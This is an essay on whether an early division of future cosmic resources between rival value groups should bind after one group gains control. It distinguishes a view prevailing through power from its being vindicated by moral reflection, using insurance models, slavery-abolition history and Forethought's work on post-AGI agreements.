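# Prevailing by Power versus Being Vindicated by Moral Reflection

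## Dividing the future before the rivalry is settled

A technologically advanced civilization might one day reach other stars and use their energy and matter, and the holders of rival value systems would want to use these resources in quite different ways. (A value system, or view, is a set of moral commitments about how to use resources. Its holders are the people or other agents who accept it.) The holders could compete for the resources, or they could make an early division, which is an agreement on shares reached while nobody knows how the rivalry will end.

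The rivalry can end in two ways. One group may gain control of the resources through luck, growth or force, or moral reflection may show that one of the views was correct all along. Parties who agree to an early division don't yet know who will gain control or which view reflection will support. Whether they still owe each other their shares afterwards is a question about both ethics and agreements, and people's answers tend to depend on what they think morality is.

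Suppose a welfare group wants to fill distant star systems with happy lives, while a preservation group wants to leave those systems untouched. Neither can reach them yet, and each thinks it has roughly an even chance of getting its way everywhere. They consider agreeing now to divide the systems permanently, with half going to each group.

Tomasik (2013) discusses a similar case in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*. Deep ecologists want to preserve Earth's ecosystems, including all the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering even if it means losing most wild habitat. Each side has a 50% chance of winning everything. If victory is worth 100 to a side and defeat 0, continuing to fight has an expected value of 50 for each. But the ecologists care more about big animals and species diversity than about termites, so the welfarists can offer to remove 60% of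 the suffering wild animals, choosing the ones the ecologists would miss least and keeping some copies of everything. Tomasik values that deal at 60 for each side. The numbers are invented, and the ten-point gain depends on the assumption that each side cares about some parts of its program more than others.

The same could hold for stars. If the preservation group cares most about systems with strange planets, and the welfare group mostly wants bright stars for their energy, a sensible division gives each group more than half of what it wants. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a more lopsided division. A majority with ordinary moral views takes the Milky Way, and a smaller group of total utilitarians, who want as much total wellbeing as possible, takes every other reachable galaxy,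 so both groups get a future close to the best one by their own standards.

Not every agent should want such a deal. Tomasik imagines one who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. To this agent, a guaranteed half of all matter is worth a quarter of the maximum, while a 50% chance of getting all of it is worth half the maximum, so the agent gambles. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

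Dividing the future is a form of moral trade, which Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, defines as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his first example, Victoria, a vegetarian, gives 1% of her income to fight global poverty, and in return Paul, who cares about poverty but not about animals, stops eating meat. Either can end the arrangement at any time, which releases both. The two groups can't easily copy that term, because a division that either could leave at will would last only until one was strong enough to take everything, and protection against that outcome is a large part of what they want.

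### Why the agreement has to come early

Insurance is the standard comparison. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract that covers lightning damage, but only if they sign it before lightning strikes the house. Economists call the standpoint before the outcome is known *ex ante*, and some agreements benefit both sides only from that standpoint.

Information can leave people worse off if it arrives before they have agreed to share a risk, which economists call the Hirshleifer effect. Hatchondo (2005), in *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices*, gives a simple example with two people, one good and two possible states of the world, with probabilities that both people know. If they can trade before the state is revealed, they share the risk. If the market opens afterwards, they have nothing to trade. Hatchondo also cites a survey of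 people whose relatives had a hereditary form of breast and ovarian cancer, in which 57% declined a free test for the gene. One of the reasons they gave was the possibility of losing health insurance.

But information can improve investment as well as spoil insurance. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer 1971) describes a community of identical people. If they can only exchange goods, they should give up nothing to learn in advance which state is coming. The information becomes valuable if they can also invest. Each can give up one unit of corn today for two and a half units in one future state or the other, but not both, so public news about the future lets everyone invest for the state that will arrive. Moral reflection plausibly has both effects, preventing deals that depend on ignorance and helping people see what is worth building. Much of the dispute over early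 agreements is about which effect is larger.

Cosmic distances are a practical reason to divide the future early. Tomasik considers a congress for the Virgo Supercluster, which is 110 million light-years across. Delegates sent by radio from its edge would take 55 million years to reach the center, and the decisions would take another 55 million to travel back. He concludes that the easiest time to divide the universe is before the first probes leave. But he notes that a perfect bargain at the start works only if the parties' descendants keep the same goals for billions of years.

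### Three things the parties may not know

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives the fullest statement of the general case. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly whatever human minds can do.) The essay concerns the run-up to an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI enormously speeds up intellectual and technological progress. Its basic argument is the ordinary one for voluntary contracts, that everyone who signs improves their prospects by their own standards and nobody else is hurt. It adds that, for anyone unsure which value system is right, a future divided among several is probably a better bet than a future under one. The essay sorts early agreements by what the parties are uncertain about.

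Rivals may not know which of them will end up with the larger share. In Forethought's example, the United States and China agree to split future resources while neither knows which of them could otherwise seize everything. If both prefer a safe share to a gamble, both gain, and on the essay's assumptions the expected gain shrinks as the odds become clearer. The equal division of the star systems is an agreement of this kind, and its shares stay fixed whatever happens later.

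The parties may also not know how much there will be to share, or how much good it will do. Suppose Beth agrees to pay Bill if space resources go to private owners by 2060, and Bill agrees to pay Beth if they don't. The value Bill places on resources keeps growing as he gets more of them, while Beth's levels off, so in effect he insures her. Different moral goals can motivate such deals just as different attitudes to risk can. Clara wants resources most in a world where they could relieve a lot of wild-animal suffering. David doesn't share that concern, so he agrees to pay her in that world, and she agrees to pay him if they end up in a world where resources couldn't do this.

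People can also trade on uncertainty about morality itself, and this case matters most for what follows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a totalist view is correct, on which the value of a future is the sum of the wellbeing in it. Ava believes each unit of resources would then do 100 times as much good as otherwise. Ben has no strong moral view and values resources equally either way. Each starts with 50 units whether or not totalism is correct. Ben agrees to give Ava his 50 units if it is correct, in exchange for 6 of hers if it isn't. His expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4, and her expected moral impact rises from 545 to about 1,040.

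Ava can do little better than that by trading with Ben alone, since he has no more to sell. In a large market she might multiply her impact by about ten at most. That limit depends on the probability of the totalist case (one in ten), not on how much good she thinks resources would do in that case.

Ava and Ben have made a conditional division, in which the shares depend on a later event, here a verdict about ethics. Forethought sees it as an advantage of such deals that they tend to move resources toward people who act on the true moral view, whatever that is. The welfare group and the preservation group have instead agreed to take half each, with no provision for what happens if one of them turns out to have been mistaken.

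### The case for waiting

Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a short version of the essay, describes as widely held the opposing view that people should put off consequential decisions until they understand more and have had time to reflect. The best-known form is Ord's "Long Reflection". In a passage that opens *For A Deep Reflection*, he imagines a humanity that has secured its long-term survival and can take its time "to reflect upon what we truly desire". Hanson (2021), who rejects the idea in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes proposed lengths from centuries to millions of years.

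Waiting may not be possible. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the criticism that making humanity safe would itself require large and irreversible choices about space, global governance and the enhancement of human minds. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* gives the example of nuclear war. Ending that risk might require a world government, or one power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, but the reflection was supposed to consider such a political order before anyone established it.

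The worry behind the proposal still applies despite this criticism, and Forethought treats it as the main objection to early deals. People may sign away enormous things before they are wise enough to know what they are giving up. In the 1990s the Russian government gave all citizens equal vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people, living through hyperinflation and unfamiliar with stock markets, sold theirs almost at once for trivial sums, and a small circle of insiders became rich.

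The essay distinguishes two kinds of regret. Someone who loses a bet regrets the result, but everyone knew there would be a loser. Someone who later sees that their reasoning was bad, even given what they could have known then, has a stronger complaint. To protect such people, Forethought suggests testing participants' understanding, capping what anyone may stake (perhaps at 10% of their eventual claim), and providing ways to void deals that were foolish when made. With these safeguards, it cautiously favors allowing some early deals.

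The two groups could also partly combine waiting and dividing. They could settle now who decides about which stars, then leave the stars alone for ten thousand years while both sides think. But under a fixed division, nothing they concluded could change the shares.

### What it would mean for one group to be right

Both groups might admit to moral uncertainty, which is being unsure what one ought to do. Knowing all the other facts may not settle it. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) opens with Alice, who could spend £20 on a pleasant restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria. She may know exactly what the nets do and still be unsure whether she is obliged to buy them.

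What she is unsure *of* depends on the nature of morality. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. For a realist, "distant stars should hold happy lives" could be true even if every living person preferred them empty. Moral anti-realism denies that there are such truths, and it comes in several forms:

- **Subjectivism** makes moral truth depend on somebody's attitudes. On the simplest version, one outcome is better than another if the speaker prefers it. On more refined versions, what counts is what the speaker would prefer after idealized reflection, with full information, enough time and no errors of reasoning.
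- **Expressivism** holds that moral statements mainly express attitudes, such as approval or a commitment to act, and do not describe facts.
- **Error theory** holds that moral statements do try to describe objective moral facts, and that there are none, so claims about what anyone ought to do are all false.
- **Constructivism** holds that moral truths are whatever a suitable procedure of reasoning or agreement would produce. Most forms count as anti-realist here, since the truths depend on the standpoint of those who reason.

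Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* notes that academic philosophers often class subjectivism as a weak kind of realism. The narrower sense of realism, which excludes subjectivism, is the useful one here because it allows both groups to be wrong about something whose truth doesn't depend on either of them. If subjectivism is true, each group might be right by its own standard. Whether long reflection would bring those standards together is a separate dispute.

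People also differ in what motivates them. Two members of the preservation group, Ruth and Daniel, might both believe that leaving the stars untouched is right. If they learned that it was wrong, Ruth would change sides, but Daniel would not, because he wants the stars left alone whether or not that is right. Philosophers say that Ruth wants to do what is right *de dicto* (roughly, "of what is said"), whatever it turns out to be, while Daniel wants a particular end *de re* ("of the thing itself"). Many people have both motives. Until the moral question is settled, Ruth and Daniel may vote the same way and sign the same agreement, so an observer could not tell which motive each of them has.

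The motives do not always match the theories. Daniel can be a realist who doesn't care enough about moral truth to give up his stars, and Ruth could be a subjectivist who wants to follow her own idealized judgment. Forethought suspects that Daniel's attitude is more common, and that many people would regard their fully reflective selves as alien creatures whose advice they need not take.

None of this need matter when the parties make a deal. Ord says it makes no difference to moral trade whether moral disagreement is more like a clash of beliefs or a clash of desires, since either can give people a reason to trade. But that only addresses entering a deal, and for most of his paper he sets aside whether a trade could be bad by the standard of the correct moral theory, if there is one.

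A reader commenting on Forethought's short version objects more bluntly that history is full of stronger parties who broke their earlier deals. They may well do so again, but that doesn't settle whether they ought to keep their word.

Suppose the two groups sign. Some centuries later, the welfare group controls every ship and could take the untouched half without a fight. Does it still owe that half to the preservation group? Suppose instead that power stays evenly balanced, and long and careful reflection shows that the welfare group was right about the stars. Does the preservation group still keep its half?

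## Gaining control and being shown to be right

If the welfare group gains control of every ship, it can decide what happens to the stars. Moral reflection that supports the group's view changes what people have reason to believe about the stars, though every ship may still be where it was.

A view *prevails* when its holders gain control over the resources or decisions in dispute. They may gain it through luck, war, inheritance, elections, good arguments or anything else, and their view may be correct or mistaken. A view can prevail to different degrees, as when its holders control 60% of the star systems rather than all of them, and they can later lose that control.

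Reflection *vindicates* a view when the view is correct and someone has done the thinking that shows it is. A correct view that nobody has yet managed to support is not vindicated. Neither is a mistaken view that everyone accepts after long reflection, even though everyone will think it is. The definition does not involve power. Unlike control, which can pass back and forth, vindication cannot be lost, although people can discover that a view they thought was vindicated never was.

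Reflection *refutes* a view when it shows the view to be mistaken. Until it does one or the other, the view is simply unsettled, however few ships its holders have. (A subjectivist has to add by whose standard the view is correct or mistaken, but the definitions work either way.)

A view can have both kinds of success, either one, or neither:

| | Reflection has vindicated the view | Reflection has not vindicated the view |
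|---|---|---|
| **The view has prevailed** | The welfare group controls the ships, and careful reflection has shown that distant stars should hold happy lives. | The welfare group controls the ships because it built them faster. Nobody has settled what should happen to the stars. |
| **The view has not prevailed** | Reflection has shown that the preservation group was right, but the welfare group controls the ships and is filling the stars anyway. | A small sect wants to arrange the stars into a portrait of its founder. It has no ships, and reflection has shown that it is mistaken. |

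The history of slavery provides real examples, assuming that slavery is wrong and that people have good arguments to show it. An abolitionist in South Carolina in the 1830s had good arguments but no power, while the slaveholders around him held power despite their bad arguments. The abolitionist's view has since gained power, and the slaveholders' view has lost it.

Rousseau's *The Social Contract* (1762) gives the classic reply to the claim that whoever wins is in the right, which would mean that a view can't prevail without being right. Force is a physical power, he says, and yielding to it is an act of necessity or at most of prudence, so he can't see how it could produce a duty. If it did, the right would pass to whoever became stronger, and anyone who could get away with disobedience would be entitled to disobey. Such a right would end when the force did, so calling it a right would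 add nothing. When people say that all power comes from God, he answers that all sickness does too, and people still call the doctor. He also imagines a brigand surprising him at the edge of a wood. He would be forced to hand over his purse, but if he could find a way to keep it, the brigand's pistol would not give him a duty to hand it over.

Rousseau is writing about the duty to obey, not the truth of moral views, but his reasoning applies to both. If control made a view correct, "distant stars should hold happy lives" would be true while the welfare group had the larger fleet and become false when the preservation group overtook it. Nobody arguing about the stars means that their claim depends on who has the larger fleet. The stronger group may still be right, but its strength doesn't make it right.

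### Hard cases

The definitions are easy to apply when ships come under someone else's control and nobody's beliefs change, but harder to apply when control and beliefs change together.

In the nineteenth century, polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church, and the US federal government put intense pressure on the Church to end it. In 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, reported a divine revelation that it should prohibit plural marriage, and the Church did so. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* calls the revelation convenient, and mentions the episode alongside countries that gave up slave trading under British pressure and the embrace of democratic values in Germany and Japan after the Second World War.

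The opponents of polygamy prevailed in 1890. They first changed what Mormons did, and in time Mormons' beliefs changed too, which made the victory more complete. But the victory did not show that polygamy was wrong, because the government would have had the same power over the Church if polygamy had been acceptable. Present-day Mormons may still have excellent reasons for disapproving of it. If so, those reasons would vindicate their view, and the events of 1890 would only explain how they came to hold it.

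Growth is a harder case because nobody has to do anything wrong. Forethought describes how values could spread without persuasion or coercion. People who care about the distant future tend to save more, and altruists may also choose to have more children, so such people could eventually control most of the world's wealth. Suppose the welfare group and the preservation group start with equal wealth, and the welfare group's wealth grows by 2% a year while the preservation group's grows by 1%. After 500 years, the welfare group has about 138 times as much as the preservation group, or more than 99% of their combined wealth.

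A group that outgrows all others through patience has prevailed almost as fully as a conqueror would have. It may have a much better claim than a conqueror to what it owns, but that doesn't show that its goals are right. People with all sorts of goals can be patient. As Forethought notes, patient people may be selfish or follow a misguided ideology, and it could even turn out that discounting the future is right. Growing faster than others is therefore no reason to accept a group's moral views, such as the view that distant stars should hold happy lives.

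Prevailing and vindication come closest in honest persuasion. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) describes William Henry Brisbane, a Baptist minister and slaveholder in South Carolina who edited a proslavery paper. In 1835 he read a textbook chapter by Francis Wayland that criticized slavery as a violation of slaves' right to personal liberty, and it shook him. He found that he could not refute Wayland without rejecting his own republican principles, yet he went on justifying slavery.

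At that moment the argument had convinced Brisbane, but the abolitionists had gained no new control. If he had freed his slaves because of Wayland's chapter, their view would have prevailed in one household, and it would have done so because of the reasons for it. According to Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, this requires a person to encounter a sound argument, recognize that it is sound, and adopt its conclusion on those grounds.

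Even then, one convert doesn't vindicate abolition. Wayland's argument left Brisbane unable to keep both slavery and his republicanism, but a more stubborn man could have rejected republicanism instead. To vindicate abolition, reflection would also have to support the principles that Brisbane was unwilling to give up.

Manipulation can produce agreement that is just as sincere. Hassan lists several reasons people give in during an argument that are unrelated to its merits. A gifted speaker can persuade them to accept a fallacy. In one study he cites, young Chinese men were more likely to accept an unfair offer if an attractive woman made it. In a 1936 experiment, Sherif put people in a dark room with a spot of light that seemed to move. At first they perceived very different movements, but their judgments converged when they had to describe the movements to the group. Hassan thinks they were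 probably afraid of standing out.

Suppose the preservation group gives up because the welfare group hired better speechwriters. The welfare view has prevailed but has not been vindicated, even if every former preservationist now believes it and swears to have thought it through. The useful test is whether they would have changed their minds even if the argument had been bad. If so, they were responding to the speaker's delivery or to their neighbors rather than to the reasoning. This can be hard to find out, because the two kinds of persuasion look alike from the outside and may feel alike from the inside. A manipulator may also happen to be right, in which case a correct view has prevailed but still has to be vindicated in some other way.

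Suppose the welfare group seizes the ships and then sets up an inquiry into the value of distant stars. It pays for the inquiry, appoints its members and waits ten centuries, and the inquiry finds in its favor. Whether reflection has vindicated the group depends on whether the inquiry could have found against it. Forethought expects that many people will want only reflection that assumes some favored belief, such as environmentalism or a religion, and cannot depart from it. Politicians do something similar when they choose advisors who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out. If the welfare group chose the inquiry's members this way, it has prevailed without being vindicated.

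But perhaps the members had the preservation group's best arguments in front of them, and would have reported the opposite if the reasoning had supported it. In that case their finding may be a real vindication, and who pays them is only a reason to check their work. When one side owns all the ships, it is even harder than usual to decide who may declare a view refuted.

### Whether winning is evidence of being right

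Height doesn't imply weight, but tall people still tend to weigh more. In the same way, prevailing might be evidence that a view is correct even though it doesn't guarantee it. How good the evidence is depends on how likely the view was to win if it was correct, compared with how likely it was to win if it was mistaken. Bayes's rule makes this exact:

odds after the victory = odds before it × (chance of winning if correct ÷ chance of winning if mistaken)

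Suppose that exactly one of the two groups is right, that an observer initially thinks each is equally likely to be right, and that correct views win such contests 55% of the time. When the observer hears that the welfare group has won, they should be 55% confident that it is right. If correct views win only half the time, the observer's confidence should stay at 50%. Ten independent contests, all won by the same view, would raise the observer's confidence in that view to about 88%. But if a single fleet decided all ten, they count as one contest, and the observer's confidence should be only 55%.

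People who think that winning is good evidence of being right need a reason to expect correct views to do better than chance. Railton (1986) offers one in *Moral Realism*. He takes the morally right arrangement to be the one that people would rationally approve if they counted everyone's interests equally and had full and vivid information. A society that heavily discounts some group's interests falls short of this, and so has a potential for unrest. The unrest may never come, because the group may be scattered, frightened or raised to want little. But if repression weakens, the group gains resources, or its members stop believing that change is impossible, Railton expects them to push back and move the society's norms toward giving their interests more weight. His examples include rebellions against feudal estates and movements for religious freedom, the vote and collective bargaining.

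The people an unjust society shortchanges could show low morale and respond less to authority even if everyone thought the society just. Those effects would help explain why these people later come to think it unjust. So for Railton the injustice comes first and the belief follows, as it must if the spread of a moral belief is to be evidence that the belief is true.

Cohen (1997), in *The Arc of the Moral Universe*, makes a similar argument about slavery. In the summary Blake (2012) gives in a review of *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays*, slavery was unjust because it went against the material wellbeing, autonomy and dignity of slaves. The same facts made it hard to preserve, because they led other people to oppose it on moral grounds and slaves to resist in ways that cost their owners a great deal. The British campaign involved both moral opposition and resistance by slaves.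 HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes the petitions and the boycott of slave-grown sugar, then a setback during the conservative reaction to the French Revolution. The campaign's later revival, which owed something to resistance by enslaved people as well as to activists at home, led to the abolition of the slave trade in 1807 and of slavery itself in 1833.

"The injustice of slavery contributed to its demise" is what philosophers call a moral explanation, which *Moral Explanations* defines as one with moral terms in the part that does the explaining. Leiter (2001), in *Moral facts and best explanations*, complains that no one has shown that moral facts belong in the best account of the world. A skeptic could say that the misery of slaves and the cost of guarding them explain the revolts, and that the word "unjust" adds nothing. Cohen could answer that the injustice consists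 in facts like these.

That dispute matters more for whether moral facts exist than for whether winning is evidence of being right. To answer the second question, an observer only needs to know whether the features that make an arrangement wrong also tend to make it fragile. Railton and Cohen give good reasons to think they do in the case of slavery.

Railton expects at most an uneven trend, over a long time, toward including the interests of groups that can mobilize, and in other circumstances he expects the opposite. New World plantation slavery, for example, appeared late in history and lasted for hundreds of years. He thinks norms come closest to being right where almost anyone can harm almost anyone else, as with violence, theft and broken promises, and that they lag where power is very unequal, as with slavery and caste. He thinks the dominant moral views are unlikely to be right where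 large conflicts of interest coincide with large differences in power. If he is right, a victory that leaves one group with every ship gives little reason to think that group's moral views are correct.

The stars raise a further problem, because Railton's mechanism depends on people who suffer from a mistake and can do something about it. If the preservation group is mistaken, the victims are people who could have lived around distant stars but will never exist, so they can't object. If the welfare group is mistaken, it has spoiled some lifeless planets, which can't object either. The losing group might be restless, but its restlessness wouldn't show that it was right, because it would be restless either way.

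Forethought has the same worry about chickens. Humans slaughter about 200 million of them a day, and chickens can't organize or strike. Future digital minds might be even worse off, since their makers could design them never to complain. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices* replies that animals, children and the environment have all gained legal protection without any mass resistance by them. The commenter attributes this to moral deliberation being an "asymmetric" weapon, meaning that it works better against falsehood than against truth. Brisbane's discomfort is a small piece of evidence for this. But humans still slaughter 200 million chickens a day despite animal welfare laws, so if the chickens' advocates are right, the asymmetry can't be very strong yet.

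Blake doubts that injustice is fragile even when its victims can protest, because people are good at persuading themselves that justice, properly understood, supports the arrangement they already have. He thinks that economic inequality in the United States is unjust, and he cites a 2011 Gallup poll in which most Americans did not find income inequality morally troubling in itself. He also points out that many of the most repugnant features of slavery returned to the South after federal troops withdrew and Jim Crow took hold. Abolitionists had changed the law, but much of what the law was meant to achieve was lost for a long time. An observer who wants to learn from a victory should therefore first check how complete it was.

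In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill called it a pleasant falsehood that truth always triumphs over persecution. He noted that the Reformation had broken out at least twenty times before Luther and failed each time. He thought a true opinion still has an advantage, because people will generally rediscover it after each suppression until it returns in a more favorable period. If Mill is right, a defeat is very weak evidence that the losing view was mistaken. But this advantage depends on people having another chance to revive the opinion, and a group that permanently controlled every ship could deny them that chance.

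### Explaining moral change without moral truth

Prevailing moral views on slavery, democracy, the position of women and other issues have changed enormously over the last few centuries, and most people now think they changed for the better. Forethought agrees about many of these issues but thinks the trend is weak evidence that views generally move toward the truth, because people today got their values from the same history they are judging. If different values had won, the people who inherited them would also see a trend toward their own values.

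Forethought gives several explanations of the trend that don't depend on modern values being correct. One explanation is that liberal values spread in a single big wave, and different values could easily have spread instead. If China had had the industrial revolution, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union the Cold War, they might be much more authoritarian. Another is that liberal societies did better economically, an advantage they might lose once human labor has no economic value. A third is that globalization rewarded countries for conforming, because conformity made trade easier and war less likely.

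The trend also looks less steady from some points of view than from others. A total utilitarian might see the shift to smaller families as an enormous loss. By Forethought's figures, the US would now have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, and most of them would presumably be glad to be alive.

Historians disagree about how contingent abolition was. Christopher Brown of Columbia University thinks it was very contingent. In Asterisk's interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he traces the British movement to a group that came together in the late 1780s, in political and moral conditions created by the American Revolution and its aftermath. According to the careers organization 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him for its podcast, he rejects the arguments that growing wealth and education were bound to end slavery. If he is right, it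 isn't far-fetched to imagine that slavery could still have been widespread in 2023.

Britain then used its navy and diplomacy to press the change on others. To the extent that this explains why slavery retreated elsewhere, the retreat is more like one contest than ten, and an observer using the invented numbers should be nearer to 55% than to 88%. This is no reason to be less sure that slavery was wrong, because the case against it rests on what it did to slaves and would be just as strong if the abolitionists had lost.

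Some realists think the overall pattern is too broad for this kind of explanation. Hassan argues mainly against Michael Smith, who claimed that moral debate has tended to produce agreement, and that the best explanation is convergence on moral truths. Michael Huemer added that slavery and torture lost support in many countries over roughly the same period that democracy and women's suffrage spread. He thinks anti-realists have to explain all this as a large coincidence.

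Hassan responds that people also come to agree in other ways. Consumers worldwide now wear the same brands of sneakers, but nobody thinks this is because they discovered a truth about sneakers. A community may value agreement for its own sake, much as a football team needs matching shirts but doesn't much care what color they are. People also respond to rewards and penalties. Under Islamic rule from the seventh century onward, non-Muslims paid a special tax, which gave them a reason to adopt their rulers' outlook, and later generations came to hold it sincerely. Tenth-century Danes found Christianity useful when the Germans threatened their autonomy.

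These are separate stories, and a long list of them is what Huemer calls a coincidence. So Hassan also describes a single process that could produce a broad trend. He borrows it from Nietzsche without endorsing the details. In unequal societies, the weak majority resents the strong and has an interest in values that protect it, such as equality. Those values will catch on wherever societies are unequal, and they will spread into new areas of life as people find better ways to use them. The process would work the same way whether or not equality was morally important.

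Hassan seems to go too far in thinking that the mere possibility of such explanations defeats the realists' argument. A rival explanation that might be true makes the agreement weaker evidence for those views, but the agreement is no evidence at all only if people would have been just as likely to agree on the views had the views been mistaken. Nobody has shown that about slavery, and Railton and Cohen have given reasons to doubt it.

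Hassan's more careful conclusion is easier to accept. He holds that anyone who wants to use moral agreement as evidence must show, through historical work, that argument caused the agreement and that people accepted the argument for good reasons. He applies this only to ordinary people's moral views. He is guardedly skeptical about agreement among moral philosophers, but doesn't claim that his arguments extend to it. His arguments therefore challenge the inference from a view's popular victory to its truth much more than they challenge the idea that careful reflection could vindicate a view.

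### What would make a victory informative

Suppose the two groups had founded two hundred settlements instead of fighting over a single fleet. Each settlement started with equal numbers from both sides and had no contact with the others. People in every settlement could defend either view without losing their friends or livelihoods, and neither side ran the schools. Everyone agreed at the start on what would count as a good argument. A thousand years later, 180 of the settlements favored preservation.

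A member of the welfare group should take that result seriously. Safe dissent makes it less likely that people simply conform to their neighbors, as Sherif's subjects apparently did. Equal standing addresses David Sobel's complaint, quoted by Hassan, that moral arguments have often gone to people "poorly positioned to object". Because the settlements are out of contact, no single navy can have decided the matter for all of them. The thousand years matter because agreement among people who have barely started to reflect is weak evidence about where longer reflection would take them. Forethought compares this to two people who start at the same spot and walk ten meters. They will still be close together, but that is no reason to expect them to be close after a hundred miles.

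Agreement on method is probably the hardest condition to meet. Hassan, drawing on J. L. Mackie, thinks a shared method is a large part of why agreement among scientists is good evidence. Two biologists who disagree about a hypothesis usually agree about which experiment would settle it. Moral philosophers have thought experiments, analogies and conceptual distinctions, but no consensus on how much any of these proves.

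The two hundred settlements are also less independent than they look, because all the settlers are human and a bias built into human psychology would turn up in every settlement. For example, people might find it easier to care about a beautiful empty planet than about lives that haven't begun. Each settlement would need somebody to argue for those possible lives and somebody else to argue for the planets, since neither can take part.

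These conditions all make the result depend less on strength and more on argument. A welfare group that gained control by building ships faster would meet none of them. The preservation group would have lost the stars, but it would have no more reason than before to think it had been wrong about them.

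## Whether a division binds after one side gains control

Suppose the welfare group now controls every ship, and the preservation group's half of the stars is untouched only because nobody has gone there yet. The welfare group's obligations depend partly on what the two groups wanted when they signed the agreement, as a small model helps illustrate.

Each group values a share *x* of the resources at the square root of *x*. Having everything is worth 1, having nothing is worth 0, and the first few stars matter more than the last few. Each group has an even chance of taking everything, so without a deal each expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. With half of the stars guaranteed, each gets √0.5, or about 0.707. The number of stars is the same and neither group thinks better of the other's plans, so the whole gain comes from replacing a gamble with a guaranteed share, as with insurance.

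A deal can benefit both groups even if one is stronger. If the welfare group has a 70% chance of winning, it expects 0.7 from fighting, which is equivalent to a guaranteed share of 0.49. The preservation group expects 0.3, equivalent to a share of 0.09. Both groups are therefore better off with any deal that gives the welfare group between 0.49 and 0.91 of the stars, a range that narrowly includes an equal split.

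If value is linear in resources, so that every star counts the same, pooling the risk gains nothing. A 70% chance of everything is then worth exactly 70% of the stars. The welfare group would refuse anything less, and the preservation group would refuse anything under 30%. (They might still gain by avoiding an expensive war, or because they want different stars.)

The welfare group may well think this way, since happy lives around the billionth star seem to matter as much as those around the first. If it does and the preservation group does not, the two could still make a deal. At even odds, the welfare group would want more than half, and the preservation group would accept anything over a quarter. The welfare group would get the larger share, in effect because it had insured its rival against getting nothing.

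### How the odds change the terms

In Forethought's example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. One of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take almost everything, and will then control 10,000 units while the other falls to 1. Both value resources by their logarithm, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

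At even odds, each side values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal division would guarantee each side 5,000. Matching the gamble's value for both sides would take only 200 units, leaving a surplus of 9,800, or 98% of the total. The surplus falls to about 60% when one side has a 90% chance of winning, and to 8.8% when it has a 99% chance. Both sides do better with an equal split than with the gamble as long as neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning.

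The table shows the same reasoning applied to both models. It gives the shares for the stronger side that would leave both sides better off than gambling.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Square-root model | Forethought's logarithmic model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% to 75% | 1% to 99% |
| 70% | 49% to 91% | 6% to 99.8% |
| 90% | 81% to 99% | 40% to 99.97% |
| 99% | 98% to 99.99% | 91% to 99.99% |

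The ranges are wider in the logarithmic model because losing is much worse there. When losing is milder, agents have less to insure against. In another of Forethought's examples, two agents with square-root values face an even chance of ending up with 100 units or 25. Sharing equally raises each agent's expected value only from 7.5 to about 7.91.

In Forethought's model, waiting shrinks the expected surplus whatever the current odds, because the loss if news moves the odds further from even outweighs the gain if it moves them closer. If the sides always split the surplus in the same proportions, the stronger side, not the weaker, has a reason to wait. The weaker side can offer the stronger side a larger share to sign now and still do better than by waiting.

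Once one side has won, it no longer risks losing, so no new deal could tempt it to accept less than everything, and it will naturally regret signing the old one. Forethought considers ways to make the winner comply anyway, including mutual inspection and a jointly built military force. Even if the winner could safely break the agreement, it might still be obliged to keep it.

### Why winning is not a release

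The argument that the division still binds has three premises:

1. The groups made the division to cover exactly this event, in which one of them gains control.
2. Winning gives the winner no new reason to think that the loser's values are mistaken.
3. If people make an agreement to cover an event, that event does not cancel the agreement.

So gaining control does not release a group from the division. The premise about values is necessary because, without it, the winner could say that its victory had revealed something about the two views, and that the groups had insured themselves only against bad luck.

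In the square-root model, the groups clearly meant the division to apply if one side won, since each gained from it only because one of them would otherwise have taken everything. But groups can divide things for other reasons. Tomasik's ecologists and animal welfarists, for example, gained partly because they cared about different animals. Two groups could divide the stars for that kind of reason while feeling sure that neither would ever overpower the other. If one later did, it could truthfully say that nobody had been thinking about victory. The argument would then need a different first premise, perhaps that the groups agreed on permanent shares for whatever reason.

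The division also seems to bind a winner that gained control in a way nobody foresaw, for example by inventing a new kind of engine. The groups wanted protection because they couldn't tell how one of them might get ahead. Similarly, a fire policy covers a house even if the fire starts in an appliance invented after the owner bought the policy.

A better excuse is that the loser cheated. Suppose the preservation group secretly built warships, attacked and lost. The welfare group could fairly say that its rival had broken the agreement. But the attack would have released the welfare group from the agreement even if the fighting had ended in a draw. If the welfare group had built the secret fleet instead, it could hardly use the success of its own cheating as an excuse.

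Perhaps nobody cheated, and the welfare group worked harder while its rival relaxed because it was guaranteed half. Insurers have a similar problem with homeowners who stop being careful, so they write conditions into their policies. The two groups could have required each other to keep up some level of effort. If they didn't, the loser did nothing wrong by relaxing, since being able to spend less on ships was one of the attractions of the deal.

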